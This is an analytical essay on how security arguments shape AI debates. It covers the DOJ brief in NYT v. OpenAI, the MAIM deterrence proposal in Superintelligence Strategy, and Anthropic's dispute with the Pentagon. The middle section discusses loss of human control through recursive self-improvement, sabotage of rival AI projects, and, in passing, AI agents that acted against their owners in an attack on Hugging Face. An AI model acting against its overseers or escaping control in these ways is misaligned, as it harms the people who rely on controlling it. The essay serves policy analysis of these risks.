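The last step also assumes that a loss of security outweighs whatever the companies owe to writers, which the first four steps don't establish. This assumption lets a security claim override a moral one. Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, an Associated Press story, quotes the department as saying that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". The department gave writers' rights very little weight, though it didn't say they have none.

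### The legal arguments

Most of the statement is ordinary copyright argument, and IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) gives a full summary. The department made three main points:

- **Training is transformative.** A newspaper publishes an article to inform its readers, while a developer copies it to teach a model statistical patterns in language. The department compared this to *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy computer code so that programmers could use their existing skills on a new system.
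- **Outputs are a separate use.** If a chatbot reproduces an article, the newspaper may have a claim about that output, but this doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.
- **Market dilution is a mistake.** The department asked the judge in the case, Sidney Stein, to reject Judge Chhabria's theory from *Kadrey v. Meta*. It argued that copyright protects an author's expression and doesn't protect her from competition within a genre.

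The department illustrated its point about dilution with Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It said that under Chhabria's reasoning, she could have owed Hemingway something for everything she later published. Chhabria answered Judge Alsup's analogy with schoolchildren by saying that no single writer can flood a market, and the same answer applies to Didion.

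None of the three points depends on national security. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup found that training was transformative and that dilution didn't count as harm, and he reached both conclusions without relying on arguments about China. The analogy to Didion's typing would be equally good or bad if AI had no military use.

National security enters the legal analysis at one point, the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the effect on the market. The department said that the court should also consider public benefits under this factor, and it included help for national security officials, researchers, journalists and small publishers among them. Because security is only one of many listed benefits, a judge who disregarded it would probably reach the same result.

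The appeal to public benefits also weakens the claim that outputs are a separate use, because nobody benefits from training until the model produces something. A general who asks a model to summarise an intelligence report is using an output. If the court may count the benefits of outputs in favour of training, it is hard to see why it must ignore their harms. The better of the department's two objections to Chhabria is that competition from works that copy nothing isn't the kind of harm copyright prevents. This objection doesn't depend on separating training from outputs.

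Stein could accept all of the department's legal arguments without mentioning security. OpenAI would then win, but the ruling wouldn't show that the government had persuaded Stein, the "audience" in securitization theory, to see copyright as a security issue.

### The argument about small companies

The department also argued that licensing would harm competition. Only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would give them an oligopoly on training language models. The fees would also act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

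This argument has some merit, because a fee that is trivial for Microsoft could put a start-up out of business. But some of those seeking payment are small too. The typical member of the National Newspaper Association (2026), which joined other groups in a brief supporting the publishers, is a non-daily local paper with a circulation of 3,000 to 5,000. Head Topics' opinion piece *Americans don’t have to choose* adds that several AI start-ups prefer to pay for licences because they provide reliable access to material and reduce legal uncertainty. Other companies have begun to gather rights from many owners so that developers can license them together.

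The argument about small companies also fits badly with the one about security. If the largest companies can afford licences, the companies that build most frontier models can keep building them, and those models matter most in a contest with China. The department could reply that security depends on many competing developers, or that even rich companies would lose some time. Both replies are reasonable, but under either one the threat to security is smaller than the word "threaten" suggests.

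### Does defence need newspaper articles?

The first premise, that AI matters to defence, is true of AI in general, but the lawsuit concerns only the copying of articles and books to train language models. Newspaper articles do little to help a drone recognise a tank. The difference shows in OpenAI's own submission, in which Lehane asked the government to fund custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as analysing satellite images and classified nuclear work, because no commercial market exists for such models.

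The department answered that models can help security officials draw conclusions from facts reported in Times articles. Custom models also usually start from general ones, so some of a military system's ability may come from ordinary prose. But nobody has shown how much worse such a system would be if it were trained without the works whose owners refused a licence. Its training data would still include licensed works, government documents and works old enough to be out of copyright.

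The department's example also helps the Times. If intelligence analysts rely on facts that reporters gather, the country has a security interest in someone paying the reporters. Times spokesman Graham James made a similar point in the newspaper's reply, which Boston 25 News reports in full, saying that taking content without payment would undermine work "which AI needs to function". This put part of the newspaper's moral claim in terms that the government might care about. But the security version is weaker, because it would justify paying newspapers only enough to keep them in business, and a newspaper that could survive without the money would get nothing.

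### What licences might cost

The second premise, that licensing would slow American developers, depends partly on what the licences would cost. Nobody knows that figure for all training text, but Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors gives a rough sense of scale. It equals about 0.2 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

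The comparison is rough. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it isn't the price of a licence to train. It was a single payment, whereas a licence might have to be renewed. It covered fewer than half a million books, and models also train on enormous numbers of web pages. Anthropic isn't one of the four companies, whose plans include spending unrelated to training language models. A start-up would have to compare the fee with its own budget, which might be smaller than the settlement.

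The table uses invented prices to show how much these differences matter. The number of works in the third row comes from *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

| Assumption | Total cost | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One payment the size of Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | 0.2% |
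| Four such payments in a year | $6 billion | 0.8% |
| $3,000 for each of the 10.8 million works | $32.4 billion | 4.5% |
| $3,000 for each of a billion works | $3 trillion | 414% |
| 50 cents for each of a billion works | $500 million | 0.07% |

Under most sensible assumptions, large companies could afford to license everything on the internet. This would be impossible at $3,000 per web page, the settlement's price per book, but no one would pay that much for a typical page. At a more likely price, the fees would be small next to the cost of chips and data centres.

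Finding the owners is a bigger obstacle than paying them. Sag, who filed his own brief supporting fair use, thinks the department should have said more about this. He argues that songwriters' organisations can license millions of works, but the same approach won't work for billions. Developers can make deals with a few large sources such as Reddit, but these cover only a tiny fraction of what frontier models need. This is the best argument for the second premise, and the department left it out when it took no position on feasibility.

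The security argument has little force against a levy on AI companies, like the fees radio stations pay for songs, because developers wouldn't have to delay training to find copyright holders. The money might go to the wrong people, or the right people might get very little, but neither problem would give China an advantage.

The department could fairly reply that a court can't create such a system. The Times wants damages and an order to stop OpenAI from using its articles. At $750 to $150,000 per work, the range Anthropic also faced, damages for all 10.8 million works would total between $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion. A sudden ban or damages near the maximum could slow an American company far more than a licence would.

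Those dangers come from the remedy, though, and judges can deal with them when they choose one. American judges consider the public interest before they order anyone to stop doing something, so Stein could hold that OpenAI infringed copyright but let it pay and keep its models. The department itself asked him to limit any remedy to what the plaintiffs need, according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. Security concerns are relevant to that decision, but much less relevant to whether OpenAI infringed copyright.

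### Are rivals free of the burden?

The third premise is partly right. US copyright law mostly doesn't apply to conduct abroad, so a company that trains a model in China will rarely owe American authors anything under it, however Stein rules. If Chinese developers can already get the same articles without paying, as Lehane thought likely, only American companies would bear the cost of a licensing requirement.

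However, a small licensing cost would not decide the race, because only a very large one would cancel the American advantage in computing power.

EU law further complicates the premise. It has no fair use rule, but it allows companies to copy works for data mining unless the owner opts out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106 of the Act says this applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Constantin argues that European lawmakers wrote the recital to prevent the kind of advantage the US government wants for its companies. A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't create duties by itself, so European courts may still have to decide how far this one applies.

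If they enforce it, an American company that wins in New York will still have to respect European opt-outs to sell its models in Europe. A Chinese company that wants European customers will face the same requirement. The recital does not affect a model that China's army builds for its own use, which should worry the Pentagon most.

### Who should bear the cost?

The lack of compensation is the hardest part of the government's position to defend on security grounds. Even if free training data does make the country safer, it doesn't follow that writers should provide it at their own expense. Governments that take a farm for an airbase pay the farmer. *Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that Matt Topic, a lawyer for The Intercept, another news organisation suing OpenAI, described the government's position as an "uncompensated transfer" of rights from news organisations to technology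 companies.

Under US law, if a contractor copies a protected work for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner can't sue the contractor but can claim compensation from the government. REVERA notes that the department mentioned this law in a footnote only to say that it wasn't claiming OpenAI had acted for the government. The department therefore relied on the public's interest in OpenAI's copying without accepting that the public should compensate the copyright owners.

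The argument would also apply to anything else a developer buys. American companies pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and China could subsidise all three, yet nobody concludes that courts should let OpenAI take Nvidia's chips for free. Copying an article does leave the newspaper with its article, while taking a chip leaves Nvidia without one. That is perhaps a reason to set the price of training data low, but it would apply regardless of what China does.

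The Justice Department made a similar argument in June 2026, when it asked a judge in Mississippi to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and several environmental groups over the construction of a data centre by Elon Musk's company xAI. These plaintiffs had quite different complaints from the Times, but Waldvogel reports that the department again cited the country's security interest in AI.

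### Disagreement within the government

The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, had already said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. The department's statement reaches the same conclusion, so the opinion piece on Head Topics seems wrong, on the legal question alone, to accuse the department of abandoning a more balanced position. The government did change how it used that conclusion. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the statement turned a policy debate into a position in a lawsuit.

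The critic has a better case about how the administration speaks of creators. At a meeting hosted by the US Commerce Department, the G20 countries adopted principles that refer to copyright's "essential role" in supporting creators and describe AI and copyright as raising "complex legal and policy questions". There, a day after the Justice Department filed its statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged other countries to embrace fair use for AI training while finding a way to "protect artists". The Justice Department's statement left room for voluntary licences and new laws but didn't treat the legal question as especially complex.

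The US Copyright Office set out its view in a 2025 report. The administration tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, at about the time the report appeared, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while her case continued. The Justice Department told Judge Stein that her view did not "warrant deference".

The department also said that any decision to rewrite copyright for AI belongs to Congress, not the courts. The principle is sensible, but it applies to arguments about security as well as arguments about authors' incomes. If the country needs free training data to keep ahead of China, Congress can pass a law providing it and decide at the same time whether to compensate the writers.

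### Where the case stands

OpenAI and the news publishers have both asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. In a brief of 23 October, the publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It considers the training probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

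On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs in its favour, including the government's, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Its other supporters include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the former Republican senator Rick Santorum. Rijo points out that OpenAI left out every brief on the publishers' side.

Final replies were due on 6 November, with no hearing date set. Stein had not ruled by early November. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that he would probably decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

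## Superintelligence Strategy and the security case against losing control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses security arguments to support a claim about existential risk, whereas the US government used one against a moral claim in the copyright case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta later in 2025. The paper, first published in March 2025, presents uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security alongside rival states and terrorists. It recommends that governments guard against all three for their own survival.

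### Three threats and three remedies

Superintelligence Strategy describes three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI, because those that refuse fall behind, until switching the systems off would be too disruptive. Somebody might deliberately release a powerful agent without safeguards. Or a state might fully automate AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion" (a form of recursive self-improvement), and find that people can't keep up. If anyone tried this at full speed with today's safeguards, the paper describes loss of control as "highly likely and the default".

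Its strategy has three parts:

- **Deterrence.** States threaten to disable any rival's project that aims at dominance through superintelligence.
- **Nonproliferation.** States keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small rogue states. They track chips as they track enriched uranium, test models' safeguards, and have companies check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology.
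- **Competitiveness.** States make their own AI chips instead of relying on Taiwan, build drones, bring AI into military command, and write laws for AI agents.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that companies protect their model weights against terrorists but not against superpowers. It argues that securing them against superpowers would take years and do more harm than good. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would drive their talent abroad.

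Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. Leaving AI unregulated would help terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm China, which might attack it.

### How the threat should work

The paper calls its form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning goes like this:

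1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, most likely by automating AI research.
2. Its rival expects to suffer whatever happens. If the project succeeds, the state could dominate the rival and perhaps even neutralise its nuclear weapons. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
3. The rival threatens to disable the project before it is finished, starting with covert sabotage and resorting to military force only if everything else fails.
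4. The state expects to lose the project, so it holds back or lets inspectors in.
5. The state can make the same threat, so the rival holds back too.

The existential concern enters at the second step. Even if a state believes its rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, it still has reason to fear the rival's project, because the rival can't credibly promise to keep control of a system that nobody knows how to control.

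Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, but they think states need to maintain it. They want each side to say which projects it would consider intolerable and how it would respond. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. Inspections should distinguish dangerous research from ordinary services, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. The standoff is supposed to be temporary, ending with a slow, internationally supervised attempt to build superintelligence, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

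A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the threat has to be. Let G be what a state expects to gain if nobody interferes with its project, C what it loses if a rival disables the project, and q the chance that a rival does so, with G and C both measured against not trying. The expected value of trying is (1 − q)G − qC, so the threat deters the state only if q is greater than G/(G + C). If G is 100 and C is 10, mostly wasted money, q has to exceed 91 percent. If the rival would also retaliate more widely, raising C to 100, q has to exceed just 50 percent. But the rival has to notice the project, dare to act and succeed, and if each has an 80 percent chance, q is only 51 percent.

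Fear of losing control lowers G. Suppose a superintelligence under control is worth 100 to the state and losing control is worth -400. At a 10 percent chance of losing control, G falls to 50. At 20 percent it falls to zero, and the state wouldn't start the project even if nobody threatened it. Convincing governments that the danger is real could therefore restrain them more than any threat. The threat matters mainly for governments that doubt the danger or would rather accept it than lose to a rival.

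### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
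|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI progress is gradual, so it is unclear when to respond |
| The victim can see the attack coming | A rival may hide its project, or outsiders may misjudge it |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers may be able to disguise themselves |
| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows whether this would hold |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the rival can rebuild |
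| Weapons don't launch themselves | An AI system may act against its owner's wishes |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments don't yet operate this way |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM works by prevention, whereas MAD works by retaliation. A state that disables a rival's project in advance doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can restrain a project even if nobody could trace the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The focus on prevention answers the objections about attribution and striking back, but it makes those about detection and success more serious, because a state can't prevent something it hasn't noticed.

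Attribution also still affects what happens after an attack. OpenAI took days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If a similar swarm of agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, the Chinese government could easily have mistaken the break-in for American sabotage.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. To show that leaders consider preventive attacks, *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a military disadvantage is usually bearable, while superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest completely. That might be true, but leaders would have to be confident of it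 before anyone had built such a system.

### Objections and replies

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the lack of clear red lines is the main problem with MAIM. MIRI has long warned of extinction from AI. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as one red line, but a state can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, Anthropic's figures show that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it within half a year, and it is hard to identify a particular month when China should have objected.

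Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas the automation of research could go unnoticed even by people looking for it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

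Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can see a rival crossing it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

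False alarms could be just as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose a state watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and judges each correctly 90 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms will be false. An accuracy of 90 percent is optimistic, given that METR could only roughly estimate the speedup at Anthropic even with access to the company's internal data.

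Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will make states accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a working threat to get inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could begin with ordinary spying and develop into verification. That could happen, but the greatest danger would then come at the start, while both sides were relying on guesswork.

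The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. If it took only days or weeks, a rival wouldn't have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and the central estimates of Chan and colleagues are closer to that range.

Sabotage might also fail to stop anyone. MIRI expects it only to cause delays, since developers can restore earlier versions of a model and an attack would probably miss much of the hardware. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects and carried on with their own. In a RAND analysis, Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. If so, C in the calculation above would be close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter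 anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for fully automated research. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest proposal, which would slow the race without stopping it. But sabotage would also make the two sides more hostile, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors take fewer precautions when hostility is higher.

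The most frightening objection is that a cyberattack could escalate to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat isn't credible. If they do carry it out, the result could be worse than the race.

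Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack a rival's project whether or not it had a theory of deterrence. But they also want international norms to be more accepting of such attacks, which would also make attacks based on bad intelligence more likely.

Private companies build most frontier AI. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American frontier laboratories, which gives foreign spies many places to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so spying on them may be fairly easy. MAIM also assumes that a threatened government will restrain its companies, but President Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026 even when the head of Anthropic asked for one.

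MAIM is more convincing as a reason for the United States and China to negotiate than as a system that would keep the peace without negotiations. Its weakest point is detection, which both sides could improve much more safely by agreement than by spying.

### Catastrophe as ordinary security work

Some security researchers take the danger seriously but propose less drastic responses. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by specialists in AI and international relations on how the race could cause instability. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War, but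 they want the United States to deter attacks by making its AI industry harder to disrupt.

Their advice conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. If the United States protects its data centres, China loses the power to stop a reckless American project. Protection would also make a Chinese attack less tempting, so the better policy depends on whether one worries more about war or about losing control.

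RAND has also argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it recovers better from accidents and attacks. Under this approach, governments would prepare for AI catastrophes much as they do for floods or power failures, without needing emergency powers or a forecast of superintelligence. This is good advice for any disaster that leaves a functioning state behind, but it does little about the permanent loss of human control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

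### What the translation gains and loses

The security case requires a government only to protect itself, which governments are used to doing, whereas the claim that AI could kill everyone requires it to act for humanity. An example from MIRI shows the contrast. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later, "Superintelligence Strategy", co-written by a former head of Google and the head of a data company, described similar attacks as a normal part of deterrence between states. In securitization theory's terms, both justify an exceptional measure by citing a threat to survival, but the threat is to humanity in Yudkowsky's argument and mostly to states in the paper.

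Security specialists have clearly noticed the argument, though not all of them are impressed. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites it as an example of hype about military AI. There is less evidence that it has changed policy. Four months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the White House published its plan to win the AI race. The plan seeks a dominance close to the kind that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to resist by force.

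Translating existential risk into national security terms fails when a state could be safe enough by its own standards while humanity isn't. For example, the United States and China might agree to build superintelligence together and accept a 2 percent chance of losing control, because each prefers this to war. Both governments might consider that a success, but people in Brazil or Nigeria would bear the same risk without having agreed to it.

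Superintelligence Strategy does ask for much more caution than this. It recommends keeping the risk of losing control near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But this strict limit comes from the existential framing, and the paper never justifies it in terms of national security. National security gives no reason to choose that number, and the paper warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind a rival.

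"Superintelligence Strategy" treats some moral claims similarly. It suggests taxing AI services and giving each citizen control over a share of computing power, so that the profits and power from automation don't all go to a few owners. It presents these ideas as ways to maintain political stability, which it treats as part of competitiveness. This gives a government no security reason to share if it can keep order without doing so.

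In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue more broadly that AI companies and safety groups use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to speed up military adoption of AI while lowering safety standards. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later developed methods for measuring technological risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI developers have taken over that decision, and that the United States will end up with unreliable weapons that its enemies can exploit.

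One part of this charge doesn't fit *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for a far lower tolerance for the risk of losing control than a race would produce. But Compton set his limit as a scientist on a secret project, without asking the public, and Starr's principle would count against that no matter how low the limit was.

The charge about military adoption fits *Superintelligence Strategy* better. The paper explains how competition could lead armies, through a series of individually sensible decisions, to depend on AI until people lose control. It then recommends using AI in military command and cyberattacks so that states don't fall behind. It says that human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than approval of serious or escalatory attacks, and its advice on military strength sets no maximum failure rate for these systems. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that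 armies will adopt AI anyway and that "careful" adoption is better than the alternative. That may be true, but the same reasoning drives the gradual loss of control they describe.

Still, Khlaaf and Myers West overstate the role of existential arguments in this. Armies have always wanted faster and cheaper weapons, and many politicians who want to beat China show little interest in extinction. The argument they criticise probably depends mostly on the arms race, and people are just as likely to cite extinction as a reason for delay.

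### Wang's warning in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". A few days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the proof had passed several computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang took the proof as a sign that AI would soon surpass people in nearly every field, including AI research.

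His view of the danger had changed little since 2025. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The paper had made a similar claim about automated research at full speed. He also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, an outcome that resembles the gradual loss of control described in the paper.

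But Wang now described the danger mainly as one for humanity, and wanted a future in which "all humans have greater agency". *Superintelligence Strategy* had treated it above all as a reason for states to restrain each other. In 2025 the paper also used the atomic bomb as a model for deterrence, but Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reports that Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, now said many physicists would call the bomb's discovery a "homework problem" next to the Riemann Hypothesis.

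The remedy had become much vaguer. Wang wrote that a good future probably required the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with the warning but complained that it contained no commitment by Meta to slow down and no call for the government to step in. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China.

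In a second post, Wang defended Meta's record. He said the company had delayed its Muse model for months over safety and signed an accord with its competitors, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg's request is the most specific of these measures, but compliance is voluntary. In 2025, Wang and his co-authors had told governments that voluntary industry pauses couldn't end the race.

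## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for threats such as sabotage. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September it had won in one federal court and lost in another. The dispute is a conflict between a moral limit on the military use of AI and the claim that only an elected government may decide how its armed forces fight.

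### The contract and the ultimatum

Most of the facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied on the Pentagon's records and on sworn statements that the government mostly didn't dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

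In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new clause that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded drafts with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

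Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

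### Reasons of rights and reasons of reliability

In his statement of 26 February, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that he was refusing because AI can sometimes "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and because some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably.

The argument about rights mainly concerns surveillance. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". One reason is that AI can make surveillance much cheaper. Suppose, using invented prices, that an analyst paid $50 an hour needs an hour to combine one person's purchases, movements and contacts into a profile. Profiling 260 million American adults would cost $13 billion. If a model can do the same work for five cents a person, the total falls to $13 million. People could then lose a protection they had only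 because surveillance was expensive, without any change in the law.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It similarly worried that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Better models would weaken the reliability argument. If an AI system eventually identifies military targets with fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, reliability becomes a reason to use it. But better models strengthen the rights argument against surveillance, because they make it possible to watch more people for less money. A contract could have reflected this difference by letting the limit on weapons lapse once Claude passed a test agreed on by both sides, while keeping the limit on surveillance regardless of test results.

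Autonomous weapons also raise a question of rights. In a January essay, Amodei called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but a government with enough autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers. This objection will still hold in the future, but it applies much more to a leader who uses the weapons against his own country than to a war against a foreign army.

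Anthropic's limits also permit a great deal. The company forbade mass surveillance only of Americans, although foreigners have an interest in privacy too. In a June interview, Amodei said Anthropic didn't know whether the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use wouldn't have violated its limits. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. A limit that protects American democracy can reasonably cover only Americans, but it does very little for other people whom the American military might harm.

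### What the law already forbids

The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If the law already forbade both uses, Anthropic's limits would not have restricted the Pentagon any further.

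The law forbids less than Parnell implied. The Constitution limits searches and federal statutes limit wiretapping, but agencies can often buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these records into profiles of millions of people, possibly without anyone breaking the law. A Pentagon policy dating from 2012 calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, and the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

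A promise to obey the law also leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what the law allows, often in secret. Courts can review only programmes that somebody knows about and challenges. Anthropic was therefore right that its limits added something to existing law. But this helps the Pentagon's argument, because a company was forbidding uses that elected lawmakers had not forbidden.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

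The Pentagon argued that it couldn't let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. On this view, military officers should answer to the president and Congress, whom voters choose, and not to Amodei, whom nobody elected. As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which an officer under missile attack couldn't wait to do.

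Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two limits concerned broad areas of use. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations. Still, Michael's example shows a real problem, because an officer who has to telephone for an exception to a ban loses time, and is no better off if the ban allows no exceptions. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, so the two sides could disagree in the middle of a crisis about what the contract allowed.

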